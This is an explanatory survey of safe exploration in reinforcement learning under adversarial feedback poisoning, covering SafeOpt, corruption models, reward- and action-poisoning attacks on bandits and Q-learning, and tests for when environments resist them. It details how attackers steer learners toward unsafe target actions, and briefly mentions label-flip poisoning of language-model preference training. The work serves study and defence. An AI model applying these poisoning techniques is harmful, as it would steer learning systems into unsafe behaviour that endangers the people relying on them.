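# Safe exploration when an adversary poisons the feedback

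## What safe exploration is and how an opponent can falsify its feedback

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial while staying within safety limits throughout the learning. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, receives feedback on them and adjusts its later choices. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns that an action is bad by taking it, which is acceptable in a board game but much less so for a car or a robot working next to people. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the example of a Mars rover that has to collect geological samples. The scientific value and danger of the terrain are unknown at the start, and a single mistake can damage the rover.

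Everything the rover learns about danger comes from its readings. The standard theory allows those readings to be noisy but assumes that nobody tampers with them. Researchers call deliberate falsification of the feedback an agent learns from *poisoning*, and call the party who does it the adversary, attacker or opponent. Such an opponent can lead the agent into danger as well as spoil its performance, because an agent that explores safely uses its past readings to decide where it is safe to go next.

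### Rewards, costs and two scores

The usual model of the rover's task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states (where the rover is), actions, the probability that each action moves the rover from one state to another, and a numerical reward that the agent receives at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent tries to learn one with high total reward. A bandit is a simpler learning problem with no states, only a fixed set of actions, often called arms. In each round the agent chooses one action and sees feedback for that action only. Under "full feedback", the agent also sees what the other actions would have brought.

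Harm is measured separately from reward, as a cost that must stay under a limit. If harm were simply subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward could outweigh any amount of it. Good performance can also coincide with unsafe behaviour. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) give the example of an aggressive robot controller that scores very well on tracking accuracy while it overshoots and breaks the limits on its inputs. An MDP in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected cost under a limit is called a constrained MDP, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of the whole field on this model. Using the model does not by itself make exploration safe. As Murali and colleagues note, most guarantees for constrained MDPs hold only after learning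 has converged, or only in expectation, and the average cost over many runs can stay under the limit even if some of the runs ended in a crash.

Two scores measure how a learner did. The first is regret, which is how much less the learner earned than the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the notation of Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, it is

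$$R_T = \max_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( X_{k,t} - X_{I_t,t} \right),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $X_{k,t}$ is the true reward of action $k$ in round $t$, and $I_t$ is the action the learner took. Theorists look for regret that is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round tends to zero. Regret of $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, comes to 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

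The other score is constraint violation, the amount by which cost exceeded its limit, summed over rounds. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, use the "positive" version:

$$V_T = \max_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \bar g_{t,i}^{\top} x_t \right]^{+}, \qquad [z]^{+} = \max\{0, z\}.$$

Here $x_t$ lists the probabilities that the learner picks each action in round $t$, and $\bar g_{t,i}$ lists each action's expected cost under constraint $i$, with the limit set at zero. With the plus sign, safe rounds do not cancel unsafe ones. A learner that exceeds the limit by 0.5 in fifty rounds and stays 0.5 below it in fifty others has a net violation of zero and a positive violation of 25.

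Even positive violation is a fairly lenient measure. It uses the average cost of the learner's mixture of actions, because the best permitted strategy may itself mix a slightly unsafe action with a safe one. A sublinear total also allows some unsafe rounds, whereas safe exploration in the strict sense requires that, with high probability, there are none.

### SafeOpt: exploring when the readings are honest

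The best-known method that meets the strict standard is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. The learner tunes a setting $x$, such as the gains of a drone's controller. An unknown safety function $f$ gives each setting a value, and a setting is safe if $f(x) \geq h$ for some threshold $h$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

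1. Start from a set of settings that the engineers already know to be safe. These can be useless for the task. For a robot arm, as Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, observe, settings that barely move the arm will do.
2. Test a setting, take the noisy reading, and compute a confidence interval from $\ell_t(x)$ to $u_t(x)$ around the safety function at every $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user picks the small number $\delta$, the intervals must contain the true function everywhere and in every round.
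3. Certify neighbours. This step needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a known limit on how fast the function can change with distance. If $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \geq h$, where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two settings, then $x'$ is safe as well.
4. Among the certified settings, find those that might be the best and those that might help to certify more. Test the one with the widest interval, and go back to step 2.

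Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound at a tested setting is 0.6, and $L$ is 2. Then every setting within a distance of 0.3 is safe, and the learner may test one near the edge of that range, which can push the edge further out. The learner never tests anything outside the certified set, so as long as the intervals are right, no test is unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints and flew the result on a quadrotor, proved exactly this: with probability at least $1-\delta$ every experiment respects every constraint, and after finitely many experiments the learner has a setting close to the best one it could safely reach. (A better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap stays out of reach.)

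Safe exploration needs both the safe start and the limit on change. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) explain in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that without a safe start the learner may fail at its first step, and without some regularity it cannot infer anything about a decision it has not yet tried.

SafeOpt is essentially a bandit method, because the learner can test any certified setting next, whatever it tested before. A rover has to drive to each new state, so Murali and colleagues add a state to the safe set only if the rover can reach it from certified ground and get back. In their tests on grid worlds and Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as an older one, with no violations.

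All of these guarantees assume that each reading is the true value plus an error, $y_t = f(x_t) + \epsilon_t$, and that the errors average zero and are rarely large (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). Repeated readings narrow the intervals because such errors cancel out, but a constant false offset would not. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that their intervals would still hold if an adversary chose the unknown function, provided that it is smooth enough. The errors in the readings must still meet the noise assumption.

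Even then, the guarantee is fragile. Fiedler and colleagues found that existing implementations of SafeOpt replaced the proper interval width with a rule of thumb. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with one such rule, 2,862 runs tested something unsafe, compared with none when the width was valid. With a valid formula but too low a value for the function's complexity, 1,338 runs did, although the promised failure rate of 1% would allow only about 100. They also propose a variant whose safety doesn't depend on statistics. It assumes only that no error is larger than some known $E$, and certifies $x'$ when $y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x') \geq h$. Its guarantee is certain rather than probable, and because the proof uses only the size of the error, the guarantee also covers deliberate errors within that limit.

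### What the opponent can touch, and when it moves

Attacks on reinforcement learners have five main targets, according to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Agents that learn from people offer two more openings, the demonstrations they imitate and the human judgements that score them. For the rover, the channels that matter most for learning look like this:

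| Channel | What the opponent alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the number that tells the agent how well it did | the value assigned to a rock sample |
| Cost reading | the signal that measures harm | the output of the slope sensor |
| Observation | the agent's view of its current state | the camera image or the position fix |
| Demonstration | recorded behaviour for the agent to imitate | logs of an expert driver |
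| Human preference | a person's verdict on which of two behaviours is better | a flipped label on a pair of routes |
| Dynamics | how actions change the state | the wheels or the ground |

The literature does not always separate attacks that affect safety differently. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) groups false rewards and false costs together as "reward poisoning", but the difference matters for an agent that explores under a safety limit, because a false cost reading can make a dangerous action look permitted. The same paper lists action poisoning, in which the opponent swaps the agent's action for another before it takes effect. Attacks on observations typically add a small, bounded disturbance to pixels or state features (*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip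 Attacks* (2026) studies flipped preference labels in direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of answers that people have compared. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives click fraud in advertising and fake ratings in recommender systems as real-world examples.

What the opponent knows when it acts matters as much as what it can alter. An *oblivious* opponent fixes all its moves in advance, while an *adaptive* one reacts to what the learner has done. Opponents also differ in when they act within a round. In *weak* corruption, the opponent commits to a false value for every action before the learner draws its action. In *strong* corruption, it sees the learner's action before deciding what to report. According to *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), the amount of falsification can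 depend on the learner's chosen action only under strong corruption.

An adaptive opponent is not necessarily a strong one. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), the opponent may use everything the learner did in earlier rounds but does not know the learner's current choice, so the learner can protect itself by choosing at random. Wang and colleagues stress that this protection disappears once the opponent can see the current choice before acting.

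The order of moves also changes how to count the corruption budget $C$, the total amount by which the opponent may alter the feedback over all rounds. If the opponent moves second, $C$ counts only changes to the reward of the action played, so it is the sum over rounds of $|X_{I_t,t} - \tilde X_{I_t,t}|$, where $X$ is the true reward and $\tilde X$ the reported one. If the opponent moves first, the usual count adds up the largest change to any action in each round, whether or not the learner plays that action. The same $C$ therefore lets an opponent do more if it moves second.

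The papers use conflicting labels for these opponents. Wang and colleagues call an oblivious opponent "weak", an adaptive one that moves first "medium" and an adaptive one that moves second "strong". Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, uses "oblivious" for an attacker who knows the learner's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. Di and Gu use "weak" and "strong" only for the order of moves, which keeps it separate from whether the opponent adapts.

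### A hostile world or a false report

An opponent can loosen the rover's wheels, which changes what actually happens to the rover, or rewire its slope sensor, which changes only the measurements it receives. People often describe both as "adversarial feedback", and readers can easily assume that a theorem about one also covers the other.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, A and B, in each of 100 rounds. B always gives a reward of 0.5. The learner starts with A and sees a reward of 1 in each of the first 40 rounds, then 0 in each of the next ten. After those zeros, it switches to B for the remaining 50 rounds.

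Suppose the zeros are A's true rewards, and A gives nothing after round 40. Playing only A would then have earned 40, and playing only B would have earned 50. The learner earned 40 + 25 = 65, so its regret is 50 − 65 = −15, and leaving A was the right decision.

Now suppose A's true reward stayed at 1 in every round and the opponent replaced the readings with zeros. Playing A throughout would have earned 100. The learner earned 50 + 25 = 75, so its regret is 25, and leaving A was a mistake. Ten false readings, each off by 1, were enough to cause it. The learner saw the same readings in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the readings alone.

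With costs, the difference leads to harm. Suppose A's true cost is 0.5 above the limit from round 41 on. A learner with an accurate sensor detects the breach immediately and can switch away from A after one unsafe round. If the opponent holds the displayed cost at a safe value, a learner that prefers A has no reason to switch, and by round 100 it has accumulated a positive violation of 30 while its log shows a violation of zero.

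Ito explains that the appropriate score depends on the situation. If the opponent changes the losses themselves, the learner should be scored on the changed losses, because it actually suffers them. The original losses should be used if the opponent corrupts only what the learner observes. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gives the example of an advertising platform that wants to know what its users really prefer, even if the recorded clicks are misleading. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) also studies a benign environment with partly false feedback, and *CRIMED* (2023) defines its regret on uncorrupted rewards for the same reason.

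The word "corruption" does not tell the reader which case a paper treats. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses it for both real drift in the environment and malicious false information, and scores the learner on the rewards after corruption. Stradi and colleagues use $C$ to measure how far the true constraints move over time, and the learner's feedback about them is honest. The problem is hard even with honest feedback. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Shie Mannor and colleagues that no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation if the constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round.

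Could one treat a false report as just another hostile world and reuse the existing theory? Di and Gu show why that fails under strong corruption. In their model the learner sees

$$y_t = a_{I_t}^{\top}\theta_t + \xi_t + c_t,$$

where $a_{I_t}$ is a list of numbers describing the chosen action, $\theta_t$ sets the true rewards and may come from an adversary, $\xi_t$ is honest noise, and $c_t$ is the falsification. One cannot absorb $c_t$ into $\theta_t$, because the opponent picks $c_t$ after seeing the action, while $\theta_t$ has to be in place before. And the regret counts only the true part, $a_{I_t}^{\top}\theta_t$. A learner that copes perfectly well with a shifting $\theta_t$ may still have no defence against $c_t$.

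Researchers have proposed three broad ways to protect a learner from false reports. The first is to tolerate them, by assuming a limit on the total falsification and building a learner whose losses grow only gradually with that total. This approach goes back to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). The second is to secure some of the feedback, so that the learner always has a source the opponent cannot alter. The third is to treat the opponent as a player with its own aims and choose a policy that still performs well against the opponent's best response.

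## What false rewards can make an ordinary learner do

An attacker can easily steer a learner that has none of these protections, with very little tampering. Suppose an ordinary learner, which considers only rewards and not safety, chooses between two actions in each of 100,000 rounds. The good action has an average reward of 0.7. The other action is unsafe and has an average reward of 0.3. The attacker wants the learner to take this unsafe action, called the *target* action, as often as possible. The attacker sees each choice before the learner receives its reward. Whenever the learner takes the good action, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward, so the action appears to have an average reward of 0.2. The attacker leaves rewards for the target action unchanged.

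The learner now sees 0.3 for the target and 0.2 for the good action, so it settles on the target. It still tries the good action occasionally, in case its estimate was wrong, but a competent learner does this less and less often. If it does so 100 times in the whole run, the attacker has altered the rewards by a total of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The learner has taken the unsafe target action 99,900 times and lost about 40,000 in true reward.

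That total of 50 is the attack cost, the same quantity as the budget $C$ of an opponent that moves second. It stays small because the attacker changes rewards only when the learner strays from the target, and a good learner soon stops straying. The learner loses 0.1 in observed reward each time it strays, so straying 100 times corresponds to an observed regret of 10. A learner with lower regret strays less, which lowers the attack cost. The attacker could also have made the target look best by raising its reward from 0.3 to 0.8, but would then have had to add 0.5 in nearly every round, or about 50,000 altogether.

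### Bandits with random rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) works out this attack for bandits in which each action's reward varies randomly around a fixed average. An attacker who knows the averages only has to lower each rival's reward by its lead over the target, plus a small margin. Many standard learners have regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$, and against them the total change the attacker makes to the rewards also grows as the logarithm of $T$. Going from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million roughly doubles that total.

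A real attacker rarely knows the true average rewards. Subtracting the same fixed amount from every rival's rewards works only if the amount exceeds the largest lead any rival has over the target, and a much larger amount changes the rewards more than necessary. Jun and colleagues' attacker instead keeps running averages of the rewards seen so far. When the learner tries a rival, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to pull the rival's average below the target's, with a margin for statistical error.

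Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can still control two popular algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. ε-greedy usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and occasionally takes a random one. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and takes the action with the highest sum. In a simulation with two actions whose average rewards differed by 0.1, ε-greedy took the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without it. Under attack, UCB took the worse action in all but two of ten million rounds. One application that Jun and colleagues consider is clinical trials, where an attacker could steer most patients towards an inferior treatment.

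These attacks can alter a single reward by any amount. Against UCB, much of the total alteration came in a burst near the start, when a few very low false rewards dragged the better action's average down so far that the learner took a long time to try that action again. An attacker who can only falsify clicks or five-star ratings cannot make alterations that large.

### Learners built for adversarial losses

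UCB's vulnerability to false rewards might come from its assumption that each action's reward has a fixed average. Exp3 is the best-known learner that doesn't assume this. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities that shift towards those that have done well. Its regret stays of order $\sqrt{T}$ even if an adversary picks the losses, which are rewards reversed so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. One might therefore expect Exp3 to resist a few false readings.

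*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that an attacker can steer a learner to a target action even when the learner has a regret guarantee for adversarial losses. The attacker reports the maximum loss of 1 whenever the learner takes any other action and leaves the target's loss unchanged, so all reports stay between 0 and 1. The learner cannot tell these reports from true losses. Its regret guarantee therefore holds for the reported losses, under which the target is the best action, and this helps the attacker by limiting how often the learner chooses anything else. If the target's loss is always at least $\rho$ below 1, each choice of another action adds at least $\rho$ to the observed regret, so a learner with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ can make at most about $T^{\alpha}/\rho$ such choices. Ma and Zhou also proved that no attack can work against every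 learner with this regret rate if its total change to the losses is of lower order than $T^{\alpha}$.

In one simulation, an attacker altered the losses reported to the learning algorithm Exp3 to steer it toward a target action. The target always had a true loss of 0.5, while the other action had a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% of the time with it. The attacker's changes to the losses totaled about 14,500. Under attack, a variant of Exp3 designed to tolerate corruption chose the target between 63.2% and 98.3% of the time, depending on how much corruption it was set to expect.

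Even low regret on the *true* losses would not rule out steering. Ma and Zhou give the example of a target action whose loss is only $1/\sqrt{T}$ higher than the best action's in each round. A learner that always takes this target has regret $\sqrt{T}$, which is as good as Exp3's guarantee. This is a serious gap for safe exploration because an action can be almost as rewarding as the best one and still be dangerous.

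### When the target already earns nothing

Lowering the other actions' rewards works only if they can be pushed below the target's. Suppose all reported rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the unsafe target's true reward is 0. The attacker can cut the good action's reward from 0.7 to 0 but no further, so it can at best create a tie. To break the tie, it must raise the target's reward, and it must do so in almost every round. A constant bonus of 0.1 adds up to about 10,000 over 100,000 rounds, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

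Ma and Zhou's general attack, however, requires less total change to the feedback because it adds a bonus that shrinks over time. Against Exp3 the bonus in round $t$ is $t^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. It shrinks slowly enough for the learner to keep favoring the target, and the total change grows sublinearly, as $T^{3/4}$. They simulated the worst case for the attacker, with the target at the maximum loss in every round and the other action at zero. Exp3 still took the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, so an attacker can force even a target with no true reward in a bandit. The total change was about 114,000, nearly eight times as much as in the easier simulation.

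### Learners that plan ahead

In an MDP, the attacker has to outweigh the rewards that follow an action as well as its immediate reward. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ combines them. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. The attacker has a target policy, which names the action it wants the learner to take in some or all states, and may change each reward by at most $\Delta$. If it changes every reward by the full $\Delta$ in the same direction, the effects add up to $\Delta + \gamma\Delta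 + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that in the long run no attack can push an estimate further than this from the true value.

Two thresholds follow. Let $G$ be the largest gap, over all states where the attacker wants a particular action, between the Q-value of the best action and that of the action the attacker wants. Then

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G \ \text{ (the attack fails)}, \qquad \Delta > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G \ \text{ (the attack works)}.$$

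With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $G = 2$, the attack fails if the attacker can change each reward by less than 0.1, and works if it can change each by more than 1.9. The theorems don't settle what happens in between. When the attack fails, the learner does not settle on the target policy, but it may still miss the best one. It is guaranteed to learn the truly best policy only if $\Delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the *smallest* gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that designers choose rewards that put a large distance between good and bad actions.

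How long an attack takes depends on whether it adapts to the learner. Zhang and colleagues count the rounds in which the learner's table still disagrees with the target policy, regardless of how much the attacker alters the rewards. In their running example, the states form a row with a goal at the right-hand end, and the attacker wants the learner to walk left and bump into the wall. A non-adaptive attacker fixes a false reward for each state and action in advance, and the learner has to come across them all. That can take exponentially many steps in the number of states, because a learner that already prefers to go left reaches the far right only through a long run of random moves. An adaptive attacker reads the learner's table as it changes. It uses false rewards to lead the learner to one target state at a time, starting with the most distant, and teaches it the desired action there before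 moving on to the next, without undoing what it taught earlier.

The attack takes time polynomial in the number of states, at least in environments such as grids, where the agent can get from any state to any other fairly quickly. To work this fast, the attacker has to make larger changes to the rewards and can target only a few states, roughly the logarithm of the total number.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the limit on reported rewards also matters more in an MDP than in a bandit. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. If reported rewards can take any value, the attacker can force any policy on any learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, with an attack cost of the same order (ignoring logarithms). For each off-target action, the attacker reports a reward so low that nothing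 later in the episode could make up for it. The attacker does not need to know how the environment works.

If reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't teach the agent some policies with this method. The proof uses an environment with two states and two steps per episode. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and switching states gives 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. Starting from state 1, staying twice gives a total reward of 0.5. If the agent instead switches and then stays in state 2, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for switching, but the agent still gets 0.6 for staying. The target policy's total reward is therefore at least 0.1 lower, whatever the attacker reports for switching.

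Rangi and colleagues assume here that the attacker never changes the reward for a target action, such as the 0.6. How much this assumption matters depends on where episodes start. If they all start in state 1, an agent that follows the target policy never sees state 2, and the attacker could falsify the 0.6 with very little total change to the rewards. If half of them start in state 2, the agent collects the 0.6 there routinely. Closing the gap with a fixed change then means altering rewards by at least 0.1 in half of the episodes, a total of at least 5,000 over 100,000 episodes. A shrinking bonus would not help, because it can only break a tie, and here the attacker has a real gap to close.

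Rangi and colleagues showed that an attacker can escape this limit by swapping the agent's actions as well as altering its rewards. Swapping actions alone is not always enough. Whenever the agent picks an off-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent reaches the same next state as if it had chosen the target action, but without the reward. If every target action has a true reward above 0, the attacker can force any policy on the agent with total tampering of order $\sqrt{T}$.

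Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, let the attacker change the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, until the target policy beats every other policy by a chosen margin. In their experiments, changing both was more efficient than changing only one. Changing the transitions goes beyond false feedback because it alters the environment itself.

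### Environments that resist

Rangi and colleagues' example with two states shows that an environment can protect a learner that has no defence of its own. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls this *intrinsic robustness* and gives an exact test for it in linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each state-action pair. The reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$ for some unknown weights $\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. A learner can therefore use what it learns about one action to predict another, which makes the learner harder to deceive.

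In a problem with one step and one feature, let the feature's weight be 0.6. The target action has a feature value of 0.5, so its reward is 0.3, and the good action has a feature value of 1, so its reward is 0.6. If the attacker gets the learner to take the target action thousands of times and leaves those rewards unchanged, the learner works out the weight from them, and so the good action's reward. A few false rewards on the good action cannot outweigh thousands of true ones on the target. To keep deceiving the learner, the attacker would have to falsify the target's rewards too, in nearly every round.

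The general test looks for false weights $\theta^{\dagger}_h$ that would make the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ look best:

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^{*} = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad & Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ \ge\ \epsilon + Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } a \neq \pi^{\dagger}(s), \\
& \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta^{\dagger}_h \ =\ \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h, \\
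& \|\theta^{\dagger}_h\|_2 \ \le\ \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The conditions apply at every step $h$, and those involving a state $s$ apply to every state the target policy visits. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably.

- The inequality between Q-values requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least $\epsilon$ under the false rewards, with later steps taken into account.
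- The equality requires the false weights to give the target action its true reward, so that the attacker pays nothing while the learner obeys.
- The limit on the size of the weights stops the false rewards from growing without bound. It is not quite the same as keeping each reward between 0 and 1, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that the proof also works with a limit on the change to each reward.

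An environment is *attackable* for a target policy if an attacker can, at sublinear cost, make any learner with sublinear regret follow that policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes. The theorem is that an environment is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^{*} > 0$.

The earlier examples fit the pattern if reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In the opening example, the two actions share no features, the attacker can cut the good action's reward to 0, and $\epsilon^{*}$ is 0.3. For a target whose true reward is 0, $\epsilon^{*}$ is 0. In Rangi and colleagues' environment, it is −0.1 if episodes can start in either state. In the one-feature example, the equality requires the false weight to be 0.6, so $\epsilon^{*} = 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$.

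A positive gap is sufficient for the same reason that the two-action attack needed little total change to the rewards. The attacker reports rewards computed from $\theta^{\dagger}$ whenever the learner strays, and otherwise leaves the rewards unchanged. Each stray adds at least $\epsilon^{*}$ to the learner's observed regret, so the number of strays is at most that regret divided by $\epsilon^{*}$. The regret is sublinear, so the number of strays is too. Because each alteration has a limited size, the total change to the rewards is also sublinear.

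To prove that a positive gap is also necessary, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attack made the learner follow the target policy almost all the time while keeping the total falsification sublinear. The average falsification per visit would then approach zero, so the learner's estimates for the target actions would approach the truth. Since the learner keeps choosing those actions, its estimates for them must also be at least as high as those for the alternatives. But such estimates would satisfy the program with a gap of zero or more, which is impossible if $\epsilon^{*}$ is negative.

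This part of the proof needs only one learner that resists the attack, so "robust" does not mean that every learner is safe. Even in the one-feature example, the attack would succeed against a learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each action.

Robustness also depends on a strict definition of success. The target policy must be strictly the best choice at every step, in every state that it visits, and the verdict applies only to that policy. An attacker who wants the rover to end up in *some* crater can try different target policies until one has a positive gap. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of similar policies, but only if those policies visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to solve a separate program for each policy.

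Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count a tie ($\epsilon^{*} = 0$) as robust because no false rewards of the kind they permit make the target strictly better. Those false rewards leave the target's own rewards unchanged. Ma and Zhou's attack adds a shrinking bonus to the target's rewards, so it can force a target with a true reward of 0 while the total change to the rewards grows sublinearly. A clearly negative gap is therefore much stronger protection than a tie.

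### The test on simulated robots

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so to try the test on harder problems, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. Training is random and gives different features each time, so the same task can be labelled attackable in one run and robust in another. For each task, they collected 100 environments labelled attackable and 100 labelled robust, and attacked a learner in each for up to 20,000 episodes. The target policies were deliberately wrong. For example, the simulated robot Half-Cheetah was to run backwards, and the car in MountainCar was to climb the wrong hill.

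For each attack, they fitted a straight line to the total alteration to the rewards early in the run and checked whether later totals fell below it, a rough sign of sublinear growth. They also checked whether the learner ended up doing roughly what the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of environments in which the outcome matched the prediction.

| Task | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Robust: cost kept climbing | Robust: learner did not adopt it |
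|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a small grid) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions are good, but they are least reliable where errors matter most for safety. In 12% of the "robust" MountainCar environments, the learner still ended up trying to climb the wrong hill. The strict definition may explain part of this, because a car can head for the wrong hill without following the attacker's exact policy.

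Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also checked how stable the verdict is by adding random errors to artificial linear MDPs. With the largest errors in the reward weights, the verdict held in at least 98% of the clear cases but in only 60% of those with a gap close to zero. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed it. Errors in the features often did, even when small, and in a realistic task the designer has to learn the features from data. They therefore say that a "robust" verdict applies to the learned representation and may guarantee nothing about the original task.

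## The view that a learner can tolerate a limited amount of corruption

No guarantee can hold against unlimited tampering, because a learner can learn nothing from readings if an opponent falsifies all of them. Researchers who study corruption tolerance therefore seek a weaker guarantee, that the learner's loss grows at most in proportion to the total falsification $C$. This guarantee holds however the attacker distributes that total, so the designer does not need to know who the attacker is, what it wants or when it will act.

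Some loss of order $C$ is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the learner does not know which is which. For the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 whatever the learner does. Each report is off by 0.5, so the total corruption is exactly $C$. The learner cannot learn from these reports which action is better. If both actions are equally likely to be the better one, it loses 0.5 per round on average, or $C$ in total. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies similar reasoning to learning from recorded data, where the altered records can fit two different environments equally well and the learner must do badly in one of them.

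Even with uncorrupted feedback, a learner can lose about $\sqrt{T}$ in reward over $T$ rounds in the worst case while learning which action is best. The natural target is therefore regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ on the true rewards, where $C$ is the total corruption. Over a million rounds worth at most 1 each, and ignoring constants, that is a loss of about 2,000 (0.2% of the maximum reward) if $C = 1{,}000$, and about 101,000 (10%) if $C = 100{,}000$.

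### A shortcut for bandits

In a bandit with a few actions, learners such as Exp3 already reach this target. Their regret on the reported losses is of order $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary chose them. Ito points out that this regret differs from the regret on the true losses by at most $2C$, so the true regret is at most about $\sqrt{T} + 2C$.

This is consistent with the attack in which changes totalling about 14,500 made Exp3 take the wrong action in 98.5% of a million rounds. The 14,500 counts only changes to the actions Exp3 took, whereas Ito's $C$ also includes changes to the actions it did not take and comes to about a million for the same attack.

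Methods designed for adversarial rewards fail in a Markov decision process if the attacker can also alter the transitions. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) observes that these methods rely heavily on uncorrupted transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) cites proofs that without some limit on the changes to the transitions, regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

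### Wider intervals and slow learners

Many problems have far more possible settings than a learner could try. *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) studies such problems with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function everywhere from noisy readings at a few points. For each setting $x$, the method gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The standard learner, GP-UCB, tests the setting with the highest $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ controls the width of the confidence intervals.

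In one example, the function has a high peak and a lower one. The attacker lowers readings near the high peak by a third of that peak's height, until the reductions total 3.5. The learner, GP-UCB, rules out the region around the high peak early in a run of 50 tests. It then keeps testing around the lower peak, and its total loss grows with every round.

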